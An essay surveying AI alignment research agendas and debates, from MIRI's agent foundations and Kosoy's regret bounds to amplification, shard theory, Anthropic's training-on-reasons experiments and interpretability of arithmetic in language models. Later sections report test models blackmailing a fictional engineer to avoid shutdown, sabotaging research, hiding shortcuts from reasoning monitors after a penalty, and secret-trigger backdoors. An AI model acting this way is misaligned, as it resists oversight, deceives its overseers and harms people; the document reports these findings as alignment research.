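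MIRI hoped to do the same for intelligence and then build an AI from the result. Minimax, an old method for playing games, illustrates what success would look like. Suppose one move leads to a position worth 5 or −3, depending on the opponent's reply, and another leads to 1 or 2. Minimax picks the second move because its worst outcome is 1 rather than −3. People could have discovered this rule by watching themselves think about chess, and an engineer can use it to explain every move the program makes. An engineer who trains a network to predict mathematical truths has no such explanation and still doesn't know how to reason about unproved statements, because the network's method is hidden in its weights.

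Taylor also gave particular weight to the intuition that simple reasoning rules generalise even without feedback. Taylor calls a task a learning problem if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks' work. This includes translating a page but not choosing a policy for the next century. Yet astronomers make good predictions about galaxies nobody will visit, using rules of reasoning that people learned where feedback was available. An agent that acquires such rules will be competent far outside its training, whatever its goals, so an aligned AI that has to compete with it will need them too. Christiano mostly agreed but would have approached the research differently.

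Yudkowsky made a related argument in a 2021 conversation with Ngo. He said that training a system to drive red cars will also make it good at driving blue ones, and that proving theorems and manipulating people have more in common than critics realise. But he accepted that a shallow system might prove a very hard theorem by combining a huge number of memorised patterns with deep search, so by his account, success in mathematics would not show that an AI had found the deep rules.

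Christiano's side had practical reasons as well as a view about intelligence. AI safety researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, and an aligned system that performs much worse than its rivals won't protect anyone. Christiano therefore looked for ways to turn whatever technique works, such as deep learning, into an equally capable aligned version. He also suspected that the details of good reasoning are as messy as biology. In Taylor's account, the success of deep learning is evidence that AI systems usually do better when they learn their rules of reasoning than when people write them in. And since people manage without a utility function or a decision theory, an AI might be able to serve their everyday wishes without anyone working out either one first.

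Wei Dai, commenting on Taylor's account, was more pessimistic than either side, arguing that an AI that serves human values needs something complicated at its core that a paperclip-making AI does not, such as a human controller or a process for working out what people want. This extra complexity costs money to design and maintain, and it gives attackers more ways to break in. Because the complexity comes from the AI's goals, even a perfectly simple theory of reasoning would not remove it.

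### Agent foundations

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* is based on the premise that designing an aligned AI smarter than people requires theory that isn't needed to design a misaligned one. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, explain that MIRI's researchers looked for this theory by taking the standard mathematical models of an agent, finding situations where the models fail, and trying to fix them.

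Most of the trouble arises because the standard models, including AIXI, place the agent outside its world, which it affects only through fixed channels, like someone playing a video game. A real AI is a physical part of the world. It is smaller than the world it has to model, people can copy it, and it may be able to rewrite its own code. MIRI calls this subject embedded agency. It includes how an agent can hand over work to a more capable successor that it can trust, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it.

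Decision theory belongs here because other agents may be able to predict what a program will do. Suppose a reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A follower of causal decision theory takes both, since the choice can't change what is already inside. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both boxes average $11,000, and people who take only the closed box average $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory. Its followers choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of them, so they take only the closed box. Reliable prediction is more plausible for software than for people, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it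 to see what it will do.

Rice and Manheim found four different explanations of how theoretical research on agency would make AI safer, and these depend to different degrees on intelligence having simple principles. The most modest is that the research turns up some useful facts along the way, which is compatible with any view of intelligence. Supporters of a more ambitious explanation, "deconfusion", compare aligning AI without understanding agency to sending a rocket to the Moon without calculus. Deconfusion requires intelligence to have a structure that people can understand, even if only informally. "Precise specification" requires a theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI from the ground up. "Prediction" requires a theory that people can use to predict roughly how any AI will behave, even a trained network that nobody understands.

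Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it still works at two or more levels of abstraction. Shah, whose arguments they draw on, uses software to show why this matters. A programmer can write *x* + *y* without thinking about the circuits that do the addition, because the answer is almost always right. Engineers could therefore build enough layers on top of logic gates to make a search engine. The theory of evolution supports useful conclusions one step away, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics breeds resistance, but Shah doubts that anyone can build layers on such a theory. Agent foundations has to influence machine learning and, through it, AGI. If its theory is imprecise, Shah expects it to have little to offer by that point.

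Manheim questioned counting layers in a comment on riceissa's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), the post that became the paper. He pointed out that every layer loses some accuracy, and thought precise theories were better because people could calculate how much they lose. This seems a better criterion than the number of layers. Newton's mechanics is false, but engineers can calculate that its error is negligible at the speed of a car. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for applying a theorem about ideal agents to a network with billions of weights.

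### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy leads a separate programme with more definite targets. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove that a particular AI design is aligned, given stated assumptions. Kosoy argues that experiments alone cannot provide such a proof, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results will hold for new domains, larger systems or different algorithms.

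The central tool is regret, which measures the price of having to learn. For an agent that acts *T* times in some environment,

regret = (expected total reward of the best strategy for that environment) − (expected total reward of the agent)

Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of plays and another on 40%, and an agent doesn't know which is which. Someone who knew could expect $600 from 1,000 plays. If the agent tries each machine 50 times and then stays with the better one, it can expect $590, so its regret is $10. A regret bound is a proof that an agent's regret stays below some limit in every environment of a given class. The limit should grow more slowly than the number of actions, *T*. If it is √*T*, for example, the average loss per action is at most 0.01 after 10,000 actions and 0.001 after a million. When the reward accurately reflects what people want, a regret bound also guarantees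 alignment to some extent.

AIXI has no useful bound of this kind over all computable environments, because some environments contain traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. For example, an agent might have to choose between two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other nothing forever. In a second world, the buttons are swapped. However intelligent the agent is, its first choice has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in at least one of these worlds, so its expected regret there is at least *T*/2. Kosoy's partial solution lets the AI hand control to a human adviser when it is unsure whether an action is safe. A critic objected that an adviser who doesn't understand nuclear reactors cannot judge an AI's plan to build one. Kosoy suggested that the adviser and the AI both keep written records of their reasoning, so that the AI would not build a reactor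 without an explanation that the adviser would have required.

Kosoy also shows that a simple world can be very hard to learn. Suppose a machine gives a reward only when the agent enters the right sequence of 20 binary digits, and the agent must start again after each wrong attempt. Apart from the fixed rules, a description of this world takes only 20 bits. But there are about a million possible passwords, and wrong guesses don't reveal which digits are right, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. Learning efficiently therefore takes more than Solomonoff's preference for short programs. The world must also have the right kind of structure, such as parts that barely affect each other or processes that run at very different speeds. For example, a hundred separate objects with ten states each have 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, but describing them one at a time takes only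 1,000 states. Kosoy is looking for a language that can describe a rich world in this way and still allow an agent to find good plans in a reasonable time.

Another difficulty is that the real world is more complicated than any model an agent could run, partly because it contains other agents. Kosoy and Alex Appel's answer, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. For instance, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a sequence will be 0 and leave the other digits unspecified. The agent then plans for the worst case that the hypothesis permits.

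Kosoy's agenda therefore needs a compact theory of intelligence and a world with enough exploitable structure, but not necessarily a compact AI. Kosoy was more confident that a mathematical theory of intelligence exists than that a strong AI could rest on a simple algorithm, and expected the final design to include some heuristics. These could make the AI more capable but must be unable to undermine the assumptions of the safety proof, so that if they failed, the AI would be weak rather than misaligned. Without a suitable theory of structured worlds, though, the proofs would apply only to toy environments.

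Kosoy's evidence for a simple algorithm is that people evolved to gather berries and escape from lions, yet went on to design rockets. Kosoy argues that if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks for ancestral problems, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that they also worked for rockets. Evolution could more easily have stumbled on one short algorithm that solves both. A critic proposed an intermediate view, in which intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little across a broad range of tasks. The critic compared this to the human body, which handles all sorts of physical jobs without a simple core. Kosoy answered that the body does have a simple core: a spine with two jointed arms, two jointed legs, and hands with fingers. The rest, in Kosoy's view, mostly adds efficiency. Kosoy still found the intermediate view plausible. That view considerably weakens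 the argument from rockets, because fairly general tricks would also explain why people can build rockets.

### Natural abstractions and selection theorems

John Wentworth, another theorist, looks for simplicity mainly in the world. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their exact positions soon become useless for predicting anything outside the container. Little matters for those predictions apart from the air's volume, temperature and pressure. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that everyday human concepts are among them, and that many kinds of learning system will discover the same ones.

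Wentworth and David Lorell have since given two exact conditions for such a summary, which they call a natural latent. It must account for everything the parts of the data have in common, and each part must be enough to estimate it. The bias of a coin tossed 1,000 times is an example. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the last 500 tosses from the first 500, and either half is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two agents make the same predictions about some data, and each uses a summary that meets both conditions, then each summary approximately determines the other.

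Under this hypothesis, it doesn't matter how tangled a network is, provided it contains concepts people can recognise. If the hypothesis is false, an AI might predict the world very well using concepts with no human counterpart, and its designers would have trouble stating a goal in those concepts. The theorem doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because it applies only where natural latents exist. Temperature is a good candidate for a natural latent, but it is much less clear that fairness or consent is one. Studies of whether separately trained networks converge on the same representations test the hypothesis more directly.

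Wentworth's other programme, selection theorems, studies what kinds of agent survive a process such as evolution, training or competition for profit. Suppose, for example, that gamblers can repeatedly stake any part of their money on a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. Those who stake everything have the highest average wealth, but only about one in 27,000 has any money left after 20 rounds. In the long run, those who stake a fifth of their wealth each time overtake those who stake any other fixed fraction. They behave as if they were maximising the average logarithm of their wealth, even if they never calculate it.

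This programme depends on selection favouring the same few structures in many different settings. Otherwise, knowing how an AI was selected will reveal little about what it is like. The betting result, like the coherence theorems, concerns only behaviour. A selection theorem could describe the inside of a network only if it accounted for limits on memory and computation.

Wentworth said in a comment on riceissa's post that he was mainly working towards a theory that could analyse the behaviour of any agent. Kosoy thought this too ambitious because of a theorem by the logician Henry Gordon Rice. The theorem shows that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Kosoy's objection rules out a theory that works for every conceivable program, but Wentworth could still succeed with the much narrower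 range of programs that selection produces. This is presumably why the two research programmes go together.

### Does the research depend on precision?

Shah inferred MIRI's view of intelligence from its choice of research. MIRI seemed unusually confident that people could learn more about ideal rationality, that this would help them build AI they understood better, and that the help would come in time to affect real systems. The best reason Shah could find for believing all three was that rationality is more like momentum than like fitness.

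Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that he saw rationality as closer to fitness, and that the value of the work didn't depend much on the difference. Fitness is a messy concept, but biologists were right to want a theory of evolution, because without one they could not explain why different animals have so much in common. Demski doesn't think there is a true rationality out in the world for people to find. He works on agent foundations because he is still confused about how to describe agents, and making AI safe seems fairly hopeless to him while people are that confused.

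Shah was not persuaded. He argued that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work will learn more by studying animals that take them than by studying reproductive fitness. Demski pointed out that biologists have built other theories on fitness, including kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also argued that a case for safety, as in computer security, needs only a few assumptions that are each very likely, rather than a theory that predicts everything. Shah answered that those assumptions would still have to be about the AI that people actually build.

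Shah eventually narrowed the question to whether any theory of rationality will be precise enough to support layers of further theory, and Demski agreed that this was where they differed. So agent foundations relies on something like the simple-principles view, but less than its critics first supposed. Demski also shared Shah's pessimism about finishing the theory in time. He went ahead because he was even more pessimistic about aligning AI without it, which is a reason to do the research even without expecting it to succeed.

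Ngo and Kosoy had a similar argument about birds. Ngo said that an abstract theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build a better bird, and that an abstract theory of intelligence might be equally unhelpful. Kosoy replied that improving a bird means modifying something messy that already exists, whereas people who design a car from scratch need mechanics and thermodynamics. Cryptographers, too, can now derive the security of many systems from a few well-studied conjectures, though their field looked like a messy craft for centuries. Theory helps designers in both cases, but today's AI developers train their systems rather than design them part by part, which is closer to breeding birds than to building cars. Kosoy's comparison works best for an AI that people build differently, or for a theory of the training process.

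Ngo later wrote that his position had shifted dramatically over several years and that he now endorsed something very close to the realism about rationality he had criticised. He added that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He hadn't reread his essay to check how close the match was, and he gave no full account of his reasons, so the change is of limited use as evidence. Ngo was the best-known sceptic in the dispute, but citing him as one is now out of date.

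### MIRI's turn to policy and the current state of the research

MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By December 2020, Soares thought this newer push had largely failed. In early 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. That May, it published a communications strategy that aimed to shut down the development of smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024).

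The main reason was that MIRI thought the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) therefore expressed more hope in an agreement between governments to halt frontier development for a very long time. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and held that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before trying to solve alignment.

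None of these reasons was that intelligence had turned out to be messy. One commenter on the announcement thought MIRI was giving up too early, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and many of them shared similar assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, and they made rapid progress once Einstein dropped it. In December 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before". Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

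Kosoy's programme is active but very small. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes a group of two researchers, Kosoy and Appel, that had spent about $400,000 in a year. Its funders included MIRI and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A crowdfunding appeal on Manifund to hire a third researcher raised nothing. In April 2025 Kosoy announced a paper, with Appel as first author, that proves regret bounds for agents whose hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified. A second paper followed in June, and the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to a call for new researchers to mentor in January 2026.

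Kosoy was fairly optimistic in 2023 that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. A later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reported that there were still more problems ready to work on than competent people to work on them. AI systems that can do research might ease this shortage. One reader considered the agenda underrated because few people are thinking about what large numbers of automated alignment researchers should work on, and Kosoy's open problems are an obvious candidate. Another reader expected that agendas relying on automated research would reduce the risk of extinction more than safety theory based on AIXI would.

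## Which alignment agendas expect a messy system?

Developers can train a network without a theory of intelligence, and some researchers hope to align one without such a theory too. They work on its training data, its rewards or the judgement of the people supervising it, so they don't have to summarise what the network contains. But each of their agendas still depends on some assumption about what it contains.

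### Christiano's amplified judgement

In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he was mainly trying to align algorithms that search through many policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keep one that works well in practice. Training a neural network is one such search. He proposed iterated amplification as a way to make an aligned version that is equally capable.

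The proposal addresses a limit of search, which can select only for what somebody can score. Nobody can readily score, for example, a plan for running a country's power grid for the next 50 years. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of the current AI and combines the answers. This is slow and expensive, but the person and the copies together can judge things that neither could judge alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new, faster model and reward it according to that joint judgement. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

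Suppose an AI can do tasks that take a person an hour, and a person can split a ten-hour task into ten one-hour tasks. After one round, the new model can do ten-hour tasks by itself, and after two rounds it can do hundred-hour tasks. Mistakes also accumulate. If each one-hour answer is right 99% of the time, the final result depends on every answer, and nobody catches the errors, then the ten-hour answer is right about 90% of the time and the hundred-hour answer about 37%. The method therefore works only if hard questions can be split up and people catch mistakes about as fast as new rounds add them.

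People could let the AI make a million decisions that take a second each, then spend a whole day examining each of 20 chosen at random. Rewarding the AI based on those 20 pushes it towards decisions that would stand up to a day's scrutiny. But if one decision in a thousand is harmful, 20 random checks have only a 2% chance of finding a harmful one.

Rare failures matter most for what Christiano calls inner alignment. Outer alignment means having a good test of whether the AI did the right thing, which amplification is meant to supply. Inner alignment means that an AI that passes the test is really trying to do the right thing, rather than waiting for a chance to do something else. One remedy is adversarial training, in which an attacker looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train the model on them. Christiano acknowledged a formal obstacle. A model might misbehave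 only when it meets a pattern that is easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce, such as a message signed with a secret key. The attacker can never supply the message, so training never corrects the fault.

He suggested two ways round the obstacle. The attacker could describe how a failure might conceivably happen without producing an example, or researchers could look inside the model for signs that it depends on the pattern. Unlike the rest of the method, the second requires some understanding of the network. His later work on "heuristic arguments", which would estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without a full proof, also requires such understanding.

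Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve the alignment problem on paper in advance, though he warned that all his numbers were made up. MIRI's researchers often point out that evolution selected for reproduction and produced people with goals of their own. Christiano replied that if breeders wanted a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than a person, they might well get one. MIRI answered that the animal would not stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence. Christiano didn't see why it would have to, since it would only need to help breed the next, slightly smarter animal. Their disagreement is largely about whether small faults build up over the generations or each generation corrects them.

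Researchers have begun to test single links of the chain. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only write training data. In about 60 hours it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for Christiano, but the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index.

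A longer chain would also depend on work that people find hard to check. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents gather the evidence that each new generation is safe and gradually take over the research. They argue that researchers could come to believe a badly misaligned AI is safe even if no agent tries to deceive them.

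### Shard theory

Christiano's method assumes little about what a network learns in training. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, is mainly an account of what networks learn. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Pope describes values as context-dependent strategies that brought high reward during training and tend to perpetuate themselves. A robot rewarded for tidying kitchens might acquire a shard that makes it reach for dirty cups when it sees them. It need not care about the reward itself, and it may never think of covering its camera if nothing like that was rewarded in training.

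Pope's main evidence comes from people. Human brains learn from reward, yet many people refuse to try heroin because they don't want to become addicts. In Pope's view, human values result from an inner alignment failure, in which people came to care about things other than what the brain's reward system selected for, and no other process has ever produced human values. Pope therefore thinks researchers should find out which values such failures produce under which conditions, then arrange for an AI to have a benign failure. To get an AI that wants to help people, developers would reward it for helping people.

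Pope expects a simple learning process to produce untidy goals. He argues that human values are what such a process should produce when given a somewhat complex reward, rather than a peculiar product of human evolution. He also thinks untidy goals would make AI less dangerous, because if even a small share of an AI's many values favour people, that share should be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. An AI with a single goal would lack this protection.

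One critic doubted that values learned in this way would survive a large increase in capability. People who avoid heroin still eat too many sweets and play too many video games, because their ancestors never encountered such concentrated rewards. An AI that likes helping people might similarly come to prefer artificial "people" who are easier to help. The critic added that an image generator makes beautiful pictures without an artist's pride in the work, so rewarding the same behaviour doesn't necessarily produce the same motive. Pope answered that people are the most general learners available to study, and that AI systems learn from data that people produced. This gives some reason to expect AI systems to resemble people, but it doesn't show that they would share the values that matter, or that the resemblance would hold for an AI far more capable than any person.

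Ngo has objected that shard theory mostly restates the default picture of a neural network as a set of heuristics. If a shard is any learned influence that some situation triggers, every heuristic is a shard, and the theory is as hard to refute as Sodium's. But shard theory also includes the claim that what a system values depends on what training rewarded and in which situations. Researchers can test this by varying the training situations and seeing where good behaviour breaks down.

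### Training on reasons

Anthropic has run experiments of roughly this kind, though not to test shard theory. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. Most of Claude 4's alignment training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and left it to act alone. They concluded that the model had fallen back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes much science fiction about dangerous AI. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Both findings fit the idea that good behaviour was tied to the situations in which training had rewarded it.

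Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI resists temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
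| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

To produce the reasoning in the third row, they told the model to think carefully about ethics and be open about its uncertainty, then deleted this instruction before training the model on its answers. The model thus learned to reason this way without being told to.

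The last row is the most surprising, because the advice looked very little like the test. A user described an awkward situation, such as one where breaking a rule would achieve a reasonable aim, and the AI replied in an ordinary chat, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

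Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covered a much wider range of behaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such dilemmas risky because it makes the test less likely to detect a problem that is still there.

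They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on the principles described in documents they were trained on beforehand, so examples of good behaviour evidently don't determine what a model learns from them.

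If a network's values were separate rules, each tied to its own kind of situation, advice given in a chat should hardly affect what the network does alone with a set of tools. The experiment is evidence against this most fragmented view of learned values, but it doesn't show that the network contains a compact ethical principle. The advice may instead have strengthened a large cluster of habits that go together in human writing about decent people, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why their methods work. The new character also had not taken hold completely, since models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

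A later statement from the same company is less hopeful. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious method transferred poorly, and they reached better methods by trying many datasets. They also warned that their techniques might work less well on more capable models. The effects of training can also spread too far, as in emergent misalignment, where teaching a model one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in unrelated situations. Some alignment training clearly transfers, but nobody can yet reliably predict which training will. Lindsey cites the need to anticipate such effects as one reason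 to study models' internal workings.

### Do patches leave the cause in place?

Advocates of principled AI predicted this kind of trouble when they warned of patch resistance. Google reported an example in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, which on its own would have looked like a success. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

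The penalty had trained the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but it left at least some of their causes in place and made those causes harder to find. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode is limited as evidence for patch resistance in general, because this patch acted on the description of the fault, and one that acts on the fault itself might do better.

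Chen and colleagues tested patches of that kind on ten faults, including deceiving users, flattering their opinions and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Teams of AI agents proposed training methods for small open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

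They ran each method on three to five tests of the same fault and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. This forced the agents to look for changes that worked on every version of the fault.

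For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, they also reduced the fault in conversations of one to five turns that an AI auditor had designed to provoke it. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

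The faults became less common but did not disappear. In two runs aimed at reducing flattery, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also note that fixing one fault can make another worse. For example, training a model to give consistent answers can entrench its existing bad tendencies. They therefore tackled all ten faults together in the early version of Opus 4.8 and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. They did not check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which a model might relearn the faults.

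The experiments suggest that patch resistance depends on how broad the patch is, and that the original argument was too sweeping. That argument works best for a system with one underlying goal, which will find another route to the goal if a patch blocks the first. In a system made of many separate rules, a patch could remove the whole cause of a failure, but many other failures would remain to be found. The trained models seem to lie between these extremes. Training against one narrow test fixes little beyond that test, as expected of a bag of heuristics, but training against several versions of a fault also fixes versions that weren't in the training. However, all ten faults were already known and easy to measure, and the agents couldn't have worked on a fault that had no test.

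### Needing mess or tolerating it

Christiano's method can work on a messy system but doesn't depend on one. He told AI Impacts that aligning expert systems, which follow rules that people write down, would probably involve much of the same reasoning as aligning learned ones. If networks turned out to have a simple core, his method would still apply, and looking inside them for hidden faults would be easier. Chen and colleagues' approach doesn't need a messy system either, since the agents choose methods by their results. A simple core could make their approach less reliable if the core included a bad goal that affected behavior in ways no test covered.

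Shard theory requires messiness only in a system's goals. The learner Pope describes is simple, and an AI with many shards could still plan using a simple, general method. But if training reliably produced a single compact goal, there would be no mixture of values to adjust and no minority of friendly values to prevent the worst outcomes.

Training on reasons comes closer to needing an orderly system. Anthropic hopes that one written account of good character will guide a model through situations that nobody listed in advance. That can work even if the model's knowledge and reasoning are messy, but its values have to be connected well enough for what it learns in one situation to apply in others. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that a model's values are sometimes this connected, though Lindsey's assessment suggests that they often aren't.

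## Do trained networks run algorithms or heuristics?

Interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal computation, so it can test both views on existing networks. Researchers have studied addition especially closely because the right answers are undisputed and general methods are well known. Three groups looked at addition in nearly the same language models. One described a bag of heuristics, another trigonometry and the third a single adding mechanism, but their findings conflict less than these labels suggest.

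### How researchers find a circuit

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and several thousand neurons. A neuron responds to a pattern in a list by adding a fixed set of numbers to that list. The strength of the response is the neuron's activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for every possible next token.

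A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuits behind arithmetic using activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts. For example, they ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the output of one attention head or one layer of neurons with the saved version. If the correct answer, 158, became less likely and the first prompt's answer, 38, became more likely, that component mattered. They repeated this for every component at every position in the prompt and averaged the effects over many prompts.

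Next they checked whether the important components were enough on their own. They replaced the output of everything else with its average over all the arithmetic prompts, which removes any information about the particular problem. As a score, they divided the model's rating of the correct answer by its highest rating for any answer, and from this they calculated

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the whole model − score with nothing)

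For example, if the score is 1 for the whole model, 0.50 with every component averaged out and 0.98 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 0.48/0.50, or 0.96. In Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, the circuits for the four basic operations reached 0.96 on average. So these circuits are enough to produce the answers, though other circuits might be too.

### Three accounts of addition

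When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and neurons in the second half of the network compute the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do this. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers, most of the plots had a recognisable pattern. One neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Some others respond when the first number is even. Simple rules like these matched 91% of the top neurons. Three other models, the largest with 70 billion weights, gave similar results.

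The problem 226 − 68 illustrates how such rules can combine. One rule might favour answers between 150 and 180, and another might favour answers that end in 8, as the last digits require. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. A third rule could use remainders on division by 3. Dividing 226 by 3 leaves 1 and dividing 68 leaves 2, so the answer must leave 2 (1 − 2 is −1, and adding 3 gives 2). Of the three candidates, only 158 does. Each rule adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit it, and the model picks the answer with the highest total rather than eliminating candidates one at a time.

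Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, which contradicted the researchers' idea that it might have too few rules for some problems. The difference was that those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly. Some rules also had gaps. For example, a neuron for problems with an even first number might respond to most of them but not when that number is 226.

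Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a later version of Llama3-8B. They found that each model stores a number as a position both on a line and on several circles, a shape they call a generalised helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle that repeats every *T* numbers, a number *a* has the coordinates cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), so 36 and 56 share a position on the circle where *T* = 10. The models add by rotation. On that circle, 36 + 59 starts at 6 and moves nine places on, to 5, and on the circle where *T* = 100 it ends at 95.

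Neighbouring numbers on the circle of 100 are less than 4 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 if that circle were used alone. 94 and 95 are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10 and opposite each other on the circle of 2. The small circles help separate 95 from its neighbours, and the circle of 100 distinguishes it from other numbers ending in 5.

To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark overwrote a number's activations with values calculated from the helix. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for values from a polynomial fit. They also identified which layers build the helix for the sum and which read the answer from it. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they accept that rotation may be one method among several.

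These two accounts overlap a good deal. For example, a neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 8 can be described as a heuristic, as in the first account, or as detecting a position on a circle with period 10, as in the second.

The best evidence that the pieces form one mechanism comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). When Llama-3.1-8B is asked a question such as which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It could instead have moved six places round a circle, since it was already known to arrange the months in a circle of twelve.

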